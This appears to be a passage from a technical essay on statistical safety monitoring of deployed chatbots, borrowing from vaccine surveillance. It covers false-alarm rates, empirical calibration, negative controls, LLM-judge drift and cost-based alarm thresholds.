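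A second paper compares several remedies for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors may respond to a high score by scheduling a follow-up appointment. In this paper, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, consider assigning follow-up at random, with known probabilities that still favour the patients who seem to need it. If $p_i$ is the probability that patient $i$ gets no follow-up, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient returns to hospital and 0 otherwise, the rate that all $n$ patients would have had without follow-up is roughly

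$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\text{ without follow-up}}\frac{Y_i}{p_i}.$$

Among the 1,000 patients above, each untreated high-risk patient has $p_i = 0.1$ and so counts ten times. The estimate is $(12/0.1 + 40/1)/1{,}000 = 16\%$, which is correct, since 120 high-risk and 40 low-risk patients would have fallen ill without treatment. But the estimate is noisy, because each untreated high-risk patient affects it as much as ten low-risk ones. A hospital that doesn't want to randomise can estimate the probabilities during a trial period before monitoring starts, if it has recorded everything that influences the doctors' treatment decisions.

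The last remedy checks whether the model's predictions are too extreme for any group of patients, given the treatment each patient received. It uses no weights, so rare combinations of risk and treatment cause fewer problems.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of decline, each starting at the 500th patient. A test that ignored the doctors' response was the fastest when the decline affected everyone, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began to act on it. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for the response, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful. Randomising sped up detection when the decline affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the decline affected the more numerous patients without follow-up. Feng and colleagues conclude that the check for extreme predictions, used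 on ordinary hospital data, would be a reasonable choice here. But this check can raise an alarm about a small group for which the model was never accurate. The model declined in all 12 simulations, so they don't show how often each method raises an alarm about a model that is still good.

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they act on a flag. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users flagged as suicidal would harm themselves without help, and that showing them a crisis line prevents 15 of those cases. The developer would then record only 5 cases of harm per 1,000 flagged users. A manager could conclude that the classifier is too sensitive and raise its threshold, which would take help away from people who need it. Withholding help at random from people in danger would be unacceptable, but the developer could randomly assign two forms of help and compare them.

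A rollback removes evidence in the same way. If a developer withdraws an update after an alarm and nobody comes to harm, the update may have been harmless, or the rollback may have prevented the harm. Replaying saved conversations on the withdrawn version can help distinguish these explanations.

### Which methods suffer most

Long lags are worst for methods that rely on confirmed harm, such as searches of complaints and comparisons with expected rates. They can also bias disproportionality, even though it compares shares of reports, because serious harms may take longer to report than minor faults. In the earlier example, 12 of 400 reports about a new version concerned self-harm, and the proportional reporting ratio was 4.0. If other complaints arrive at once and self-harm reports take eight weeks on average, then after four weeks only two or three of the 12 will have arrived. The ratio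 would be about 0.9, which would not suggest a problem. Comparing each version with earlier ones at the same age would largely remove this bias.

Revisions undermine a test most when it relies on only a few cases, as vaccine monitoring often does. A few corrections make little difference to a classifier count in the thousands, and a developer that has kept old conversations can run a new classifier on them. Continuous tests on logs are the most likely to be misled by bad proxies, because logs seldom contain the harm itself. Interventions distort the results of any method that checks predictions against later outcomes.

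Randomized comparisons between versions are the most reliable method for these outcomes. The lag and most revisions affect both groups alike, and counting everyone's eventual outcomes measures the combined effect of the model and people's responses to it. But these comparisons can't make a slow harm appear sooner, and the faults of any proxy they use also affect their results.

The case for proxies therefore depends on how well changes in them predict changes in confirmed harm from one update to the next. A proxy can fail at this even if flagged conversations lead to more harm than unflagged ones. In the medication example, they did so both before and after the update, yet flags fell as harm rose. A developer could test a proxy on its own product by taking past updates whose effects on confirmed harm are now clear and checking whether the proxy moved in the right direction each time. A proxy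 no better than chance would be right about five updates out of five only 3% of the time.

The same replay could show how much time the proxy would have saved over a test of confirmed outcomes, if each test uses only the data that existed on each date. For this, the developer needs a copy of the records as they stood each week, including reports later corrected or withdrawn. None of the studies above has done this for a chatbot. Until a developer does, it would be sensible to start a review or pause a release as soon as a proxy triggers an alarm, and to keep testing confirmed harm to find out whether the proxy still works.

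## How many false alarms are acceptable

A team that starts a review whenever a proxy triggers an alarm needs enough capacity for the reviews. The number of reviews depends on the false-alarm limit, how many measures the team watches, and whether the limit holds outside a simulation. It didn't hold in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, where nine of ten alarms were false and chance could explain only two to four of those nine.

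### Hundreds of tests at once

Suppose a developer tracks 50 kinds of harm in each of ten groups of users. If each of these 500 measures has an average run length of a year, they will produce $500/52$, or about ten, false alarms a week. Measures that draw on the same conversations will tend to raise false alarms in bursts, but the average stays the same.

Tracking only the total would avoid most of these alarms but would miss local problems. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a fall in quality on a single topic. A test on the pooled scores never detected it, while separate tests for each topic often did.

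The developer could instead make each test stricter. With an average run length of 100 years per measure, the 500 measures would raise about five false alarms a year. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory of what this costs. The shortest achievable delay is roughly $\ln(\text{run length})/I$, where $I$ is again the average weekly step after a real rise. In the assistant example, $I$ is 0.77, so a run length 100 times as long adds

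$$\frac{\ln 100}{0.77} \approx 6 \text{ weeks},$$

during which about 200 more people would be harmed.

The same change adds very little delay when data are plentiful. For a classifier that flags 2,000 conversations a week, it would delay detection of a doubling by about an hour. So it makes little sense to give every measure the same limit. If the 450 measures with plenty of data had a run length of 100 years and the 50 rarest had a run length of two years, the developer would get about 30 false alarms a year.

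Statisticians also have standard corrections for testing many things at once. Under the Bonferroni correction, which the test for over-represented groups also uses, a threshold of 20 dollars becomes 10,000 dollars for 500 tests. Detecting a doubling in reports then takes about eight weeks longer. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false.

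Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, found that this limit conflicts with an average run length. An alarm rule set by an average run length eventually raises an alarm even if nothing has changed, and a team that stops to report that alarm has a false discovery rate of 100%. They propose a limit on the error that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time. At 1% a week, for example, a team that monitors for ten weeks on average before reporting would have a false discovery rate of at most 10%.

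Their version of Benjamini–Hochberg raises $k$ alarms together if at least $k$ of the $K$ measures have evidence worth $K/(\alpha k)$ dollars, where $\alpha$ is the weekly rate. With 500 measures and a rate of 1%, a measure that rises alone needs 50,000 dollars. If ten rise together, each needs only 5,000, so the alarm comes about three weeks sooner. This helps when a bad update causes several kinds of harm. A developer that only needs to decide whether to withdraw the update can add up the evidence from all the measures, which can be faster still but doesn't show which ones have changed.

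### When bias causes more false alarms than chance

These corrections assume that the team knows the expected rate for each measure. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Using US health records on people vaccinated against H1N1 influenza in 2009–10, they checked 93 negative controls every month for nine months. These are outcomes the vaccine shouldn't affect, such as hepatitis C, so any alarm was false.

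One design compared the 28 days after vaccination with the 28 days after an ordinary clinic visit a year earlier, adjusting for age and sex. The other compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times. The target chance of a false alarm was 5% for both designs.

| Correction | False alarms, historical comparison | False alarms, self-controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
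| Repeated looks only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Without any correction, the historical comparison raised false alarms for 26 of the 93 outcomes. Correcting for repeated looks removed nine of these alarms, and correcting for bias removed 16. The self-controlled comparison had little bias to correct. Schuemie and colleagues had no outcomes that the vaccine was known to cause, so we can't tell from these data how many real harms the corrected tests would miss.

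One outcome in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* (Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the bias can be. The previous year's rate implied 3.4 cases of bruised toes in the 28 days after H1N1 vaccination, but there were 14. The MaxSPRT score was 9.12, far above the critical value of 1.73. When the study compared the same people with themselves at other times, the relative risk was 1.07 and the alarm disappeared. Vaccinated people were probably more prone to illness and injury of every kind, or saw doctors more often.

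An error in the expected rate is more likely to cause a false alarm as data accumulate. Suppose a team expects 2,000 flags a week, but the true average has always been 2,100. After one week, the excess is about 100 flags, and random variation is about 45. After a year, the excess is about 5,200, and random variation is only about 320. The expected rate is still wrong by 5%, but the test now shows overwhelming evidence of a rise, even though the true average hasn't changed.

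Schuemie and colleagues correct for this by *empirical calibration*. They estimate the relative risk for every negative control, work out how much of the spread chance can't explain, and treat the rest as the method's typical bias. If $\hat\beta$ is the logarithm of the relative risk for a new outcome and $s$ is its standard error, the calibrated score is

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}},$$

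where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bias. An ordinary test assumes that both are zero. More data shrink $s$ but leave $\sigma$ alone, so the test can't become more certain than its record on the negative controls justifies.

Calibration also makes small rises undetectable. If $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the 5% excess in flags never raises an alarm, but neither does a real rise of less than about 18%, however long the team waits. The vaccine studies had this problem too. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that most historical comparisons raised false alarms on 20% to 100% of negative controls and missed few of the simulated harms. After calibration, false alarms fell to the intended level, but the comparisons missed more of those harms.

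Calibration also assumes that the bias for the new outcome resembles the bias for the controls, which Schuemie and colleagues admit is "a leap of faith". Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested this by simulation in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. Calibrated confidence intervals usually contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones, especially when the bias came from an unmeasured difference between the groups. But the correction was much weaker when the controls didn't share the bias of the outcome being studied.

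#### Allowing for a small rise

A simpler protection is a *tolerance margin*, a rise that the test ignores, like the $\varepsilon$ of Podkopaev and Ramdas. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses a general form of this idea, limiting false alarms for every process in a permitted set. With a 10% margin, the assistant's developer tests against 2.2 reports a week instead of 2, and detecting a doubling takes about five weeks instead of four. With a 25% margin, detection takes about eight weeks.

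The team has to choose the margin before it sees the data. In simulations in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a monitor that set its allowance after seeing each outcome raised three times as many false alarms as its limit permitted. Schuemie and colleagues warn that people severely underestimate bias, particularly in studies they designed themselves, so a margin based on negative controls is safer than one based on the team's opinion.

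### What could serve as a negative control for a chatbot

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. The stricter one requires a control that the product doesn't affect and that has the same sources of bias as the harm being studied. The other, calibration, doesn't require each control to match exactly, but it needs many controls, typically 50 to 100.

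For complaints, a developer might use those about billing or passwords, which a change to the model shouldn't affect. These would reveal the effect of a redesigned complaint form, but not that of a newspaper story about chatbots and suicide, which wouldn't make people complain about their bills.

The first message from each new user is a good candidate for checking classifier flags, because an update can't have influenced what users write before they get a reply. If flags for distress in first messages rise after a release, the classifier or the users have probably changed, and the team should expect the same bias in its other flags.

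In linked health records, bruised toes might again serve as an outcome that the AI system doesn't affect. But a general assistant gives advice on almost everything, so it is hard to be certain that any outcome is unaffected. For example, an assistant that persuaded people to take up running could change how often they bruise their toes.

Sham updates are probably the easiest controls to collect. The team picks past dates on which nothing changed and runs its usual test as if a new version had come out on each. If a test with a 5% limit on false alarms raises an alarm after 15 of 60 sham updates, its real false-alarm rate is closer to 25%. The team should space the dates out, because tests that share weeks of data aren't independent.

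### When the judge changes instead of the product

Many developers use a language model as a judge to score their product's answers. If the company that supplies the judge updates it, the scores can fall even though the product hasn't changed. A developer might then withdraw a good version, or dismiss a real problem as a change in the judge.

A common way to watch for this is to compare the judge's recent scores with human labels and rerun a 5% test after every new score. When Li tested this method on streams in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the 60 streams of assistant answers and 67% of the 60 streams of summaries. An e-process raised a false alarm on about 3% of the same streams.

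To tell a changed judge from a changed product, Li adds a fixed set of answers that people have already scored:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 answers with human scores, called anchors.
2. After every fifth new answer, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. An e-process tests whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones has changed.
3. Another e-process tests whether the product's scores have fallen.
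4. If only the product test raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchor test raises one too, before the product test or within a set number of answers after it, the verdict is "judge".

The product can't affect the anchors, so they work like negative controls. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores rose slightly. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed the change to the product. That error was easy to avoid here, because the product test only checks for falling scores.

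Li then told the original judge to mark more strictly, which made the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly returned the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also contained a real fall in quality, but the verdict was still "judge", so a team that gets this verdict has to repair the judge and then check the product again.

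The anchors must also provide evidence quickly enough. With only 50 anchors, one rescoring per 20 answers and a waiting period of only 50 answers, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers, because the product test reached its threshold first. The recommended setup cost about two-thirds as much as having the main judge score everything.

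The anchors are old answers, so they can't show that the judge misses dangerous advice written in a new model's style. People still need to check a sample of fresh conversations.

### Drift detectors that raise alarms on unchanged data

Many companies run *drift detectors*, programs that compare today's inputs with a reference set. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common ones for 30 simulated days on US census data that never changed. The worst was the population stability index, or PSI, which sorts the data into bins and adds up

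$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of today's data and the reference data in bin $i$. An alarm above 0.2 is the industry standard.

| Cases per day | Days with a PSI false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The standard PSI threshold does not change with sample size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about $9/n$ for $n$ cases. That is 0.045 for 200 cases but 0.18 for 50, which is almost enough to trigger an alarm. A team that applied the threshold to a small group of users would therefore get frequent false alarms.

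The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions where they differ most, raised false alarms on at most 0.4 of the 30 days on average at every sample size. Singh's figures for this test look low, because a 5% test should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, even with a single input. The tables also give identical counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, although the text says the correction reduced false alarms substantially. The standard runs may already have used the stricter threshold.

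A low false-alarm count can also mean that a detector doesn't work. A method called maximum mean discrepancy raised almost no alarms on unchanged data, but it failed to detect any of the artificial shifts, even when Singh added 20 years to people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected that shift on 90% of days.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A 5% limit on false alarms is a convention, and it doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are real. Suppose a test raises an alarm when the evidence is 20 times as probable under a doubling of harm as under no change. The probability that the alarm is real is about 69% if one update in ten doubles the harm, but only about 17% if one in 100 does.

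A team can work out a better limit from what its mistakes cost. Let $C$ be the cost of responding to a false alarm, $D$ the cost of each week's delay after a real rise, and $r$ the number of real rises per week. With an average run length of $A$ weeks, the average weekly cost is roughly

$$\frac{C}{A} + rD\,\frac{\ln A}{I}.$$

A longer run length reduces the cost of false alarms and increases the cost of delay. The total is lowest when

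$$A = \frac{C\,I}{r\,D}.$$

In the assistant example, a doubling harms about 33 more people a week. If the developer values each hospitalization at $10,000, which is probably too low, each week's delay in detecting the doubling costs $330,000. Suppose a doubling happens once every two years. If an alarm only starts an investigation that costs $20,000, the best average run length is about five weeks. If an alarm automatically withdraws an update, and withdrawing a good update costs $1 million, the best average run length is nearly five years.

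The formula is rough for short run lengths, but the rules compared earlier lead to a similar result. The next table shows the total cost over two years with one doubling.

| Rule | False alarms | Cost if alarms start an investigation | Cost if alarms withdraw the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more reports in a week | 5.5 | $1.0 million | $6.4 million |
| 6 or more | 1.7 | $1.6 million | $3.3 million |
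| 7 or more | 0.5 | $3.0 million | $3.4 million |
| CUSUM, threshold $\ln 20$ | 0.9 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

So a developer should probably use two thresholds, a low one for starting an investigation and a higher one for withdrawing the update without waiting for the investigation's result.

Halme and Koivunen describe a different way to balance false alarms against delay, which Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. The method requires an estimate of how often changes happen, and raises an alarm when the probability that a change has already happened passes a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false, provided the estimate is right. They also cover harm that compounds. If each week of delay does 10% more harm than the last, the best rule adds $\ln 1.1$, or about 0.1, to every step of the CUSUM, so it raises an alarm sooner.

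How to weigh false alarms against delays in detecting harm is a value judgement. Investigations burden the developer's own staff, while delays mostly harm people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own effort will choose too strict a threshold for investigating.

### Whether people will act on the alarms

The case for sensitive alarms is that an alarm only prompts an investigation. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* gives an example from drug safety. Individual reports described abnormal uterine bleeding in women who took anticoagulants. The FDA then examined health records, found that severe bleeding was more common in these women, and supported adding the risk to the drugs' prescribing information. If the FDA had found no increase, analysts would have lost some time. Software is also easier to withdraw than a drug.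 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and a developer can replay suspicious conversations on two versions just as quickly.

But such questions often go unanswered. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for follow-up research on 56 published suspected reactions and found no study that confirmed any of them. One later study contradicted a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. Follow-up with health records can also take longer than regulators' normal deadlines allow.

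The main argument for strict alarms is that people who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch them off, which is called *alarm fatigue*. Schuemie and colleagues add that false alarms can overwhelm the scientists who have to check them and damage public confidence in a safe vaccine.

In *A nurse-centered edge–server wearable system for real-time monitoring of occupational stress*, one version of the system caught 14 of 24 stressful events but gave 9.7 false alerts an hour, too many for nurses at work. A more sensitive model caught 20 events but gave 26 false alerts an hour. Adding a second check before each alert cut false alerts to 1.9 an hour, and the system still caught 14 events.

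A chatbot developer could likewise have each alarm first trigger automatic checks of the anchors, the negative controls and replayed conversations, so that staff see only the alarms that remain unexplained. The checks have to use new information, since repeating the original test on the same data would mostly repeat its mistakes. They won't remove every false alarm. Yih and colleagues corrected some causes of false alarms in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, but considered others unavoidable in any system of this kind.

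Staffing also limits how many false alarms are acceptable, which the cost formula leaves out. If each alarm takes one person two days to investigate, ten false alarms a week would keep four people busy full time, and a team of two could handle five. With 500 measures, five a week means an average run length of about 100 weeks for each measure. Compared with a run length of one year, which gives about ten false alarms a week, this would delay the detection of a doubling in reports by less than a week. If the team kept the more sensitive threshold, its backlog would grow every week, and a real alarm could easily wait longer than that delay.

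*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, recommends reporting what share of alerts turn out to be right and how much manual work they cause. A chatbot developer that kept the same records could correct its thresholds over time. For example, if it investigated 50 independent alarms from one threshold and found that none was real, it could use the rule of three to be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such alarms are real.
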